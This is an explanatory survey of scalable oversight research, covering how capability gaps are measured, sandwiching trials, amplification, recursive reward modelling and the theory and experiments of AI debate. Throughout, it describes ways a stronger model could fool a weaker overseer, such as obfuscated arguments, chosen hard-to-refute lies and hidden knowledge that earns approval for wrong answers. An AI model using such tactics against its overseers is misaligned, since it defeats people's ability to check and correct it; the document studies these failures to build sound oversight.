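# Capability gaps assumed between supervisor and supervised in debate and weak-to-strong research

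## Overseers, overseen models and how the gap between them is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Supervision here means that a person or another model labels a system's outputs, scores them or picks the better of two, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that score well. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask for supervision of this kind that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The overseer is the party that judges, rewards or labels the outputs, and the overseen model is the one that produces them. The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen model is than the overseer.

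When an overseer can no longer tell a good output from one that merely looks good, training pushes the model towards whatever the overseer approves of, including mistakes. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra gives the extreme example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good. This does little harm in Go, because the rules determine who won and the program learns from that result. Health advice has no equivalent, so if a patient cannot judge the advice and no doctor is available, there is nothing dependable to train on. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei make the same point about human demonstrations and ratings, which both fail once a task is too complicated for a person to evaluate directly.

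*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), states that oversight becomes more difficult as the capability gap widens, especially when the system works at machine scale and speed. It does not quantify how quickly the difficulty grows. How wide a gap an oversight method can tolerate depends on the method and on the unit used to measure the gap.

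### Four methods

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. The method assumes that, when both debaters play well, arguing for the truth wins more often than arguing for a falsehood, because an opponent can point out the lie. One threat to this assumption is the obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can find the flawed one.

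In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge questions it before deciding. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline for debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) has the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

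Amplification builds a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which a human answers questions with the current model's help, developers train the model to imitate their joint answers, and the process repeats with the improved model as helper. The overseer is the human plus the model, so it is supposed to become more capable as the model does.

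Debate and amplification try to improve the overseer's judgment, while weak-to-strong training leaves it unchanged and relies on the student to outperform the overseer. A weak teacher, acting as overseer, labels the data, and a strong student trains on those labels. Researchers then compare the student with a strong ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that Burns and colleagues investigated whether the student can come to outperform its teacher, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. The usual score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers.

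### What the gap is measured in

At least five measures are in use, and a result on one does not convert into a result on another.

Theoretical work measures the gap in computing power. *AI safety via debate* treats the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the complexity class P. With two debaters who play optimally over polynomially many moves, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most theorists think PSPACE is far larger than P. The gap is enormous because the setup doesn't limit the computation debaters can use to play optimally. No real language model has a known position on this scale, so nobody can use the theorem to decide whether a particular model is fit to judge another.

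Much of the experimental work on debate instead uses an information gap, in which the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. The standard material is QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters read the story, and the judge sees only the short passages they quote. Kenton and colleagues object that this handicap is artificial. They expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge as well, so they added tasks in which the judge and debaters have the same material. They use GPQA, a set of very difficult questions, in both forms, once with an explanatory article that only the debaters can read and once without an article.

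An experimenter can immediately close an information gap, but not a gap in ability, by giving the judge the text. Success with hidden text is therefore evidence about judges who could have understood the answer but had not read the source. It is weaker evidence about judges who would not have understood the source even if they had read it.

The natural measure of the gap in weak-to-strong training is model size or training compute. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, describes the method as smaller models producing imperfect labels for larger ones. A developer knows both figures exactly for its own models. But they describe what went into a model, and two models of the same size can differ considerably in how well they judge.

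Accuracy on the task measures the gap more directly. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the share of questions that each party gets right unaided as an increasing function f(κ) of its capability κ, so a weaker judge is one with a lower unaided score. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured their judges' accuracy before any debate began. On questions with two possible answers, the human judges averaged about 48%, which is no better than guessing, and the model judges about 80% when the experimenters had planted no belief in them beforehand. Carro and colleagues did not report the debaters' accuracy. Their reason is fair, because a debater on the false side has to argue persuasively against its own knowledge, and test accuracy does not capture that skill. However,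 this means the study measures only the judges' side of the gap. Accuracy also cannot distinguish between two models that both score 100%, even if their capabilities differ.

General ratings are meant to measure the gap without tying it to one task. The most common is Elo, a system from chess that computes ratings from win rates. An Elo gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) use two Elo scores. The general score comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better, and the domain score measures skill at one particular oversight game. They model the relation between the two as a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of general ability a player is very bad at the game, and above some higher level further ability adds nothing. In their example, two superintelligent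 players of tic-tac-toe always tie. A very large gap in general rating can therefore make no difference to the result of a game. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect proxy, and that its ratings may partly reflect what people like to read. Carro and colleagues also use public leaderboards, to establish that their debater is more capable than their judges. They defend the choice by arguing that broad benchmarks cover more kinds of ability than a hidden text does.

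These measures can give very different gaps for the same two models. Suppose model A, the overseer, has 8 billion parameters and model B, the overseen model, has 400 billion, a fiftyfold gap in size. Suppose also that B's general rating is 200 points higher, which means voters prefer its answer about three times in four. On a set of school arithmetic problems, A scores 97% and B scores 99%, a gap of two percentage points. A researcher who had A supervise B on arithmetic could truthfully describe the same experiment as oversight across a fiftyfold gap or across almost no gap.

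Change the subject to difficult chemistry, with two options per question, and A might drop to 55% while B stays at 85%, although neither model has changed. Or replace A with a second copy of B and hide from it an article that the first copy can read. The gap in size is then zero, and so is the gap in rating, yet on questions about the article the two copies may be far apart. (This last case is roughly what a hidden-text debate looks like when the judge and the debaters are the same model.)

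### The gap between the two debaters

The gaps discussed so far are between a judge and the models it judges. A debate can also have a gap between the debaters, which in theory should be zero. Irving and colleagues had two equally capable systems in mind. If one debater were much better at arguing, it might win from either side, and the verdict would then reflect the debaters' abilities and reveal very little about the question.

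Experimenters usually make the two debaters equal by using the same model for both, as Carro and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5. This may not be enough. Because developers train such models to be truthful, Carro and colleagues were concerned that the two copies would drift towards the same position, so they required each debater to argue consistently for its side. Engels and colleagues also worry that models may argue some positions better than others for reasons unrelated to which position is true. Two copies of a model that are equal in general may therefore be quite unequal on a particular question.

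The distinction also affects what "a weaker judge" means. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gives two versions of the assumption that the judge is weaker. In the mild version, the judge is less capable than the better of the two consultants but may be more capable than the other. In the strict version, it is less capable than both. A method that works under the mild version might depend on the judge's ability to see through one of the consultants unaided.

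### Sandwiching

In 2021 no AI system was more capable than people in every area, so researchers had no real case of the problem to practise on. Cotra proposed looking for small cases. She noted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned from a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, plausibly enough to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it wrote what a random internet user might write. This raised the question of how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know that they had.

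In a sandwiching experiment, the researcher picks a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group must then get the model to perform as well as it would have under the more capable group's supervision. Cotra's examples include people who cannot program supervising a coding model, and people who speak only English, perhaps with a dictionary, supervising a model that translates into French.

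Bowman and colleagues worked the idea out in detail. In an inner loop, the non-experts try to align the model without the experts' help and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then check the result. An outer loop repeats the exercise with better techniques until the non-experts can succeed at the first attempt and no longer need the check. They have to manage without it because they stand in for all of humanity, who will have no experts to check their work when they face a future system.

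Their own trial was deliberately modest. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The two tasks were MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects, and QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. Alone, participants averaged 57.2% on MMLU and 48.6% on QuALITY, while the model's best scores were 65.6% and 66.9%. Participants working with the model did better than either alone, reaching 75.4% and 76.8%. Published estimates of expert performance were 90% and 93.5%.

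These results are encouraging, but the gap on MMLU was at most about eight points, and there was no gap when the model was used without special prompting, because it scored 57.2%, the same as the humans. The gap was wider on QuALITY, but the researchers created it by limiting the reading time of people who could have answered the questions given half an hour. They also dropped one participant from each task, because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, well above the model, and so did not fit the sandwiching design. Confidence was an unreliable guide, since the participants' pooled answers with the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

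A sandwiching experiment also can never test a gap wider than the one between its non-experts and its experts, because nobody can grade the result unless the expert remains more capable than the model. Answer keys extend this limit somewhat for questions that have them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* was more pessimistic and compared the set-up to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract, where the owner knows what they want but only the lawyer knows the law. The commenter thought that, even after centuries of practice, an owner who happens to know contract law would still usually end up with a much better contract.

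Later experiments have mostly kept this design but changed the participants. Kenton and colleagues, like Bowman and colleagues, use an answer key in place of the expert, but they replace the non-expert humans with weaker language models, which are cheaper and allow faster experiments. Using models also lets researchers vary the gap by swapping one judge for another, which is hard to do with people.

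### Three questions for each method

Claims about these methods are hard to compare without the same three pieces of information for each: the quantity used to express the gap, the range of gaps for which the method is meant to work or has been tested, and any failure point, meaning a gap beyond which the method does no better than the overseer alone. Finding a failure point requires a baseline in which the overseer works alone. Kenton and colleagues include one, which they call direct question-answering. Comparing debate with consultancy is not enough, because both could do worse than the judge alone.

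Bowman and colleagues measure the gap in task accuracy. It ranges from zero to about 8 percentage points on MMLU and from about 11 to 18 on QuALITY, depending on how the model is prompted. Their experiment identified no failure point. They tried one model, found that it helped, and warned against assuming that the same technique would be good enough for more capable ones.

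## Amplification and recursive reward modelling, where the overseer must stay ahead

In the sandwiching trial, people working with a model did better than either did alone. Iterated amplification uses this kind of combination as the overseer in training.

### The amplification loop

The method starts with a person, H, and a model, X, which is initially useless. H receives a hard question, thinks of a subquestion and passes it to a copy of X. After several rounds, H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for this team of H and the copies of X. They train X to predict the team's final answer without the intermediate steps. The improved X then replaces the old copies and the cycle repeats.

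Because X answers at random at first, it can initially learn only from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too. Consulting a person for every training example would take a lot of human time, so Christiano and colleagues train another model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, and use that model to generate X's training data.

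Their example of a real task is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask one copy of X to compare the designs' costs, another to compare their usefulness and another to look for risks. The cost question splits further into construction and maintenance. H decides how much each consideration matters, so X is supposed to learn H's values as well as the facts.

Throughout training, the team is, in their words, "modestly smarter" than X on its own, so the capability gap from the overseer up to the model it oversees is always zero or negative. But the gap from the unaided human to the final model has no stated limit. If all goes well, the final X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. Amplification can therefore be described as supervision across an enormous gap, if the gap is measured from the human alone, or as supervision by a more capable overseer,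 if it is measured from the team.

Amplification stalls when the overseer's lead disappears, because X can't improve by learning from a team that does no better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person can always coordinate several copies to outperform one. They argue that this requirement is modest because ten copies need only do 10% better than one, even if that is wasteful, and can work one after another if the task can't be split into parallel jobs. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of X should not have.

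Imitation also helps keep the overseer ahead. In the experiments, X was always less accurate than the team because it was learning to copy the team. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the team. X could then find outputs that the team would never have produced, and the procedure would not guarantee that the team remained more capable.

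Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. In one of them, X receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, the overseer asks X where it is after 10, then asks the same question from that position. The overseer could handle two or three shuffles without X's help, so reaching 63 was a large increase for this task. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the overseer per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

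However, H was a hand-coded algorithm in all five problems, and the researchers chose problems they already knew how to decompose. They acknowledge that the results provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Knowing everything the model knows

An overseer can be more capable than a model and still lack a fact it needs to judge the model's work. For example, a professor who knows a subject far better than a student may give full marks to an essay the student copied from an obscure book, because only the student knows where it came from.

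Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the AI version of this problem, in which a strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A for its outputs. If B's reward is an efficient estimate of an output's true value, roughly one whose errors A cannot predict, then A gets the most reward by doing what B wants. Such an estimate is hard to produce even when B is smarter than A. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the aim as an overseer that knows everything the model knows.

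A higher test score does not establish this. Suppose the overseer answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the model answers 80. If the model is right on three of the ten questions the overseer gets wrong, it has knowledge on those three that the overseer lacks. Training on the overseer's approval can push the model towards such cases, because it can gain approval for a wrong answer there.

Paul Christiano tries to define the stronger condition in *Towards formalizing universality*. Let A be the overseer and C any computation, such as a trained model. One finds out what A believes by asking it. C might not answer questions at all, so one has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, as one might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects a certain line of play to lose. Write E₁ for A's estimates, E₂ for C's, and E for the estimates of whoever is deciding whether to trust A. Then A's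 beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity Z and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of estimates,

E[Z | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[Z] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

If A dominates C, and A estimates 10 while C estimates 20, a person who learns both figures still expects the answer to be about 10, because C's estimate adds nothing useful to A's. No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with C and writes it as A[C]. This family of overseers is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under any reasonable way of inferring C's beliefs. Ideally, A[C] is only slightly more powerful than C.

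Universality is a much stronger condition than being smarter overall, because it applies to every quantity. Suppose C searches through many programs, keeps one that has predicted past data well and uses it on new cases. That record is good reason to trust the program even if nobody understands it, so A cannot ignore what it implies. This may be manageable if the program makes short deductions from a few axioms, because A can follow the deductions and conclude from the program's record that the axioms are probably true. It is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom, because A must work out which atoms make up the people in the room before it can know what the simulation implies about them.

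The condition requires only that the person *expects* A to be better informed, so meeting it gives a reason not to expect C to trick A, but no guarantee. Christiano still doubts that practical versions of amplification or debate would meet it without additional mechanisms, even if the overseer can consult the training data or inspect the model's internal workings.

He has also suggested rewarding the model for informative explanations of its actions. William Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that these incentives can conflict, because a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action. The model then earns reward for the explanation but loses reward for the action.

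### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a form of amplification in which the overseer evaluates results instead of producing answers to imitate. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to get a high predicted score. The recursive version is for tasks the user cannot evaluate alone. The user trains a first agent, A₁, in the ordinary way, then uses A₁ to help evaluate A₂, A₂ to help evaluate A₃, and so on.

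Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar and follows how the characters develop. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, including many who could never write the novel.

Here, "staying ahead" means being able to evaluate the new agent's work well enough to tell better from worse. The user and the helper may be unable to produce that work themselves, so the agent can be more capable than they are at producing it at every step. This is possible only if evaluating is easier than producing, and Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that it is "for many tasks we want to solve".

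They support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They make an exception for yes-or-no answers, which have so little content that judging one can be as hard as working it out. They expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

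The recursion also requires that the helper's task be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to evaluate, and that the evaluation cover every aspect of the result. If nobody checks whether the novel's ending makes sense, training may produce any ending. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check and another could look for omissions. They want the method to scale to superhuman agents in a wide variety of domains and set no upper limit, but they present it as a research direction that may not succeed.

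### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of the premise in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned language models built like GPT-3 to summarise some aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had flaws and write critiques pointing out individual flaws. People who saw the model's critiques found something to criticise in 78% of its summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. The researchers also asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Readers found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without.

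Saunders and colleagues then compared three abilities by the quality of the resulting answer. The score for generating is the average quality of a single answer from the model. For discriminating, the model writes two answers and picks the one it rates as less likely to be flawed, and the score is the quality of that answer. For critiquing, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious the criticisms are, and the score is the quality of the answer with the less serious criticism. Each gap is the difference between two of these scores.

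| Gap | What a positive gap means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating minus generating | The model can pick out the better of its own answers | Positive, except where models could not do the task at all; perhaps rising slightly with scale on summaries |
| Critiquing minus generating | A person can pick out the better answer using the model's critiques | Positive, with the same exception; perhaps rising slightly with scale on summaries |
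| Discriminating minus critiquing | The model detects problems that its critiques do not convey | Positive on summaries and logic puzzles, negative on addition and reading comprehension; roughly constant with scale on summaries |

The two comparisons with generating support the premise. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. The gap between discriminating and critiquing is more worrying because it suggests a failure of informed oversight, in which the model has information about a flaw that the person does not get. On summaries, this gap showed no sign of closing as models grew. It may have narrowed with scale on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to widen on reading comprehension.

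Some of the gap may not reflect hidden knowledge of particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of someone who tends to write poor summaries, and mark a summary down without finding a specific flaw in it.

The tasks also favoured the premise. People needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, and the researchers deliberately chose artificial tasks on which checking a critique was easier than doing the task. The same model acted as writer and critic, so there was no capability gap between them. The experiment is good evidence that critiques help people who could have done the evaluation themselves, but much weaker evidence about people who could not. It also tested 2022 models without the reinforcement learning that might have taught them to write more persuasive answers.

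### Tasks that do not decompose, and errors that build up

Some questions do not break down into easier ones. Saunders and colleagues give the example of evaluating a plan to solve climate change. This may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change, which makes the reasoning circular.

Christiano and colleagues concede that splitting up an interesting problem can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. They reply that the decomposition only has to generate training data, and that X may then learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole instead of working through the same steps. This is a reasonable answer about efficiency, but it makes informed oversight harder. If X relies on shortcuts that it cannot put into words, adding more copies of X to the team doesn't necessarily reveal those shortcuts to H.

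Small pieces may also contain too little context for good judgment. Christiano offered cash for the best objections to amplification, and *Prize for probable problems* lists a $5,000 award to Wei Dai, partly for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in small pieces. Larger pieces create a different problem. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano expects arbitrarily complex inputs to make people behave badly, so he would restrict what each person sees. But he recognises that people can use some of their knowledge only when they see more, so the restricted team may no longer know everything the model knows.

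Even if a task decomposes, mistakes can compound. Suppose X answers the easiest questions correctly 99% of the time, each harder level needs two correct answers from the level below, and errors are independent. Accuracy is then 98% one level up and about 72% five levels up. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild version of this. The team of overseer and X was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level below, because it needed several correct subanswers.

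Continued training reduces the problem because X passes less error upwards once it has nearly mastered the easier questions. The overseer can also check for mistakes. In a toy problem about finding the shortest path through a network, the hand-coded overseer obtained two candidates for the next step, rejected any that were not connected to the starting point and kept the one closer to the goal. Such checks work well when mistakes are easy to detect, as in a network, but mistakes in a transit plan are often harder to find.

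Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger ones in the next. They suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for errors, so that small mistakes shrink instead of growing. If someone could bound the accumulated error, and if reward modelling produced an aligned agent at each step, one could argue by induction that the whole series was aligned. They do not provide such a bound, so they cannot say for how many rounds the method would work.

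## What the proofs about debate assume of judges and debaters

In amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions, whereas in debate the models do. According to a commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the theory of debate, the person then only has to recognise that a breakdown of the question is sound, but the debaters must be capable enough to find the whole breakdown. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Their main theorem puts no limit on how much more capable the debaters may be than the judge, but it assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters who play perfectly.

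### From one statement to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues build their result one statement at a time. A polynomial-time algorithm, H, stands in for the human judge, and the two debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computation.

Without a debate, H can settle a question q only if it belongs to P. If Alice makes one statement, x, in favour of "yes", H only has to check it. H can then settle questions in NP, the class where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The round-trip problem that Leike and colleagues use as an analogy is in NP because Alice can present the trip for H to check.

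Next, let Bob reply with a statement y in favour of "no". The answer is "yes" if Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every". Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the judge can compare any two destinations but has no time to consider them all. If Alice names anything except the best destination, Bob names a better one and wins, so Alice can only win by naming the best.

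Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for every" and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that begins with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof uses the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula like the one above, with a suitable H at the end. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

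Because the theorem is stated for "some suitable H", it establishes only that each problem has a judge for which debate works, not that debate works for whichever judge is available.

### Following one disputed branch

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. A small version could have a judge who can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test many. The question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The true answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims 7.

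Alice has to split her total of 7 between the two halves of the range, so she claims 4 primes from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. Because the total is false, at least one of these claims must be false too. Bob picks the false one, and Alice has to split it the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 |
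| 9 alone | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and rules for Bob. Because her total was too high, Alice had to count an extra prime somewhere, though she could have chosen a different place for it. If she had said 6 at the start, she could have given the true count for every range, and Bob would have had no false claim to pursue.

The complete tree contains 31 claims, but the debate followed a single path through it, with four splits. Doubling the range adds only one split, so a range of a billion numbers needs about 30, and the judge's work stays small. The work of Bob, the honest debater, grows much faster. He had to know which half was false at each split, so he needed the true counts. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes time that grows roughly with the square root of the range, which is exponential in the number of digits.

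### How wide a gap the theorem allows

The gap in computation between the judge and the debaters can be exponential or larger. The honest debater may also *need* an exponential amount of computation, as Bob would for a long range. The theorem does not help a debater who is far more capable than the judge but still cannot find the false half.

Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters, but formally only the honest debater needs to be strong enough to play the winning strategy, which beats any opponent, however strong. A mismatch therefore does harm only when the honest debater fails to play it. Even between two copies of one model, one side may benefit from speaking first or last. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or having both debaters speak at once.

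The judge must also accept undisputed claims on trust. In the prime example, the judge never checked Alice's claim that there are 4 primes from 1 to 8, because Bob did not object to it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* criticises this as a strange thing for a person to do, since it assumes that at least one debater is honest. If the judge instead weighs each claim on its merits, the essay's argument supports only NP. Trust is harmless in the proof because an honest Bob would have objected to anything false. It is riskier when the debaters are two copies of one trained model, because both may miss the same false claim.

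### The honest advantage

Irving and colleagues say the usefulness of debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The theorem proves that the honest debater has an advantage, assuming perfect play and a suitable judge. This advantage follows from the structure of the problem. A false total always has a false part, so the honest debater always has a reply, and the path ends at something H can check.

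Irving and colleagues conjecture that, if the claim also holds for people and trained models, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, will come close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without debate. They suggest this could fail if both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose for a while to a debater that goes back to lying.

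Some lies are also harder to refute than others. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that lying may still benefit a debater in some cases, even if the judge can usually tell truth from falsehood. A debater can choose which lie to tell, so it is not enough for the average lie to be easy to refute.

A human judge may not be able to check the last step of a debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but they disagree about whether the free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that its uniqueness follows from the points already agreed. The researchers expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step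 that only looks logical. The theorem also assumes a judge who makes no errors, so it does not address what error rate would be tolerable.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper included one machine-learning experiment, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the debaters revealed, one at a time, four or six in total. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate*, the image shows a 5. Alice reveals the curve at the bottom to make the digit look like a 6, and Bob responds by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

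| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, no declared answers | Debate, answers declared in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won. When the debaters did not declare their answers in advance, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could switch to a different wrong digit as the debaters revealed pixels. Declaring an answer in advance prevented this. The scoring was still strict, because the liar won an image if any of the nine wrong digits would have beaten the right one.

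This is early evidence that honest debaters have an advantage when the judge has less information than they do. The judge could read every pixel it received, but it received very few. The debaters were close to the theoretical ideal, since a search algorithm chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate the results. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when debaters play well against this one judge, but it provides little evidence about whether training would teach them to play well. Irving and colleagues also played a version among themselves in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but they had not yet run a formal experiment.

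### Doubly-efficient debate

Real models cannot run for an exponential number of steps, so a dishonest debater may win if its lie takes that long to refute but not to tell. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The judge needs far less time than either debater.

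The proofs start from a set of instructions that would answer the question in T steps, some of which require human judgement. They treat that judgement as an oracle that anyone can query without seeing how it works. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, so only the judge's queries use human time.

In the simplest version, human answers are always consistent. Alice writes out all T steps, and Bob points to one he believes is wrong. The judge checks only that step, with at most one human query, however large T is. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the instructions himself. An honest debater therefore does about as much work as it takes to answer the question once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a long legal contract, where human raters would read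 a fixed number of sentences regardless of the document's length.

People are not that consistent, so another version treats each human answer as random. Suppose a researcher asks for a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of existing studies) on whether caffeine helps college students learn, with instructions to leave out studies that have clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates a 75% probability that a human rater would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

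If Bob does not object, the debaters choose the outcome of that step at random, using Alice's probability. Each contributes a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the outcome. This stops Alice from picking a series of outcomes that are each plausible but lead to a very unlikely conclusion. Irving and colleagues identified that trick in 2018 but left open how a debate could prevent it.

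If one debater plays honestly, this protocol accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time, whatever the other debater does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between these rates. The number of human queries grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to shifts in the probabilities of human answers. If the probability of every human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than Kδ.

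This condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a contract passes only if a rater approves each of its 1,000 sentences. If the chance of approval per sentence falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100% to about 37%, so K must be above 600. The protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. If each approval counts as one step, that square root is about 32. Asking several raters about each sentence and taking the majority would lower K.

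When K does not grow with the task, the number of human queries doesn't either, but it can still be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. Proofs like this often give numbers much higher than necessary, so this is a poor estimate of how many answers a practical version would need.

The theorems also cover tasks in which Alice must propose her own solution, such as a plan for the meta-analysis with a justification of each part. The debaters then need polynomial time to argue about the plan, but the proof doesn't limit the time spent finding it.

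The honest strategy in the 2023 theorems needs less computation, but the theorems cover a narrower kind of gap. They apply to work that a person could check by reading the entire record, so the judge lacks only time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may do work for which no record of reasonable length would make sense to a human. Allowing both debaters unlimited computation would widen the range of work covered, but it would bring back obfuscated arguments. The theorems also assume that debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any query, and they leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some queries.

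### Why there are two debaters

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any PSPACE question. But it does not hold in general when the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. The debate theorem still holds in that case, which is a major reason for having a second model argue against the first.

Debate needs two models with the same abilities and the right incentives, one of them truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic. They show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The judge can then check a sample. If the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, one of their protocols needs on the order of a hundred checks.

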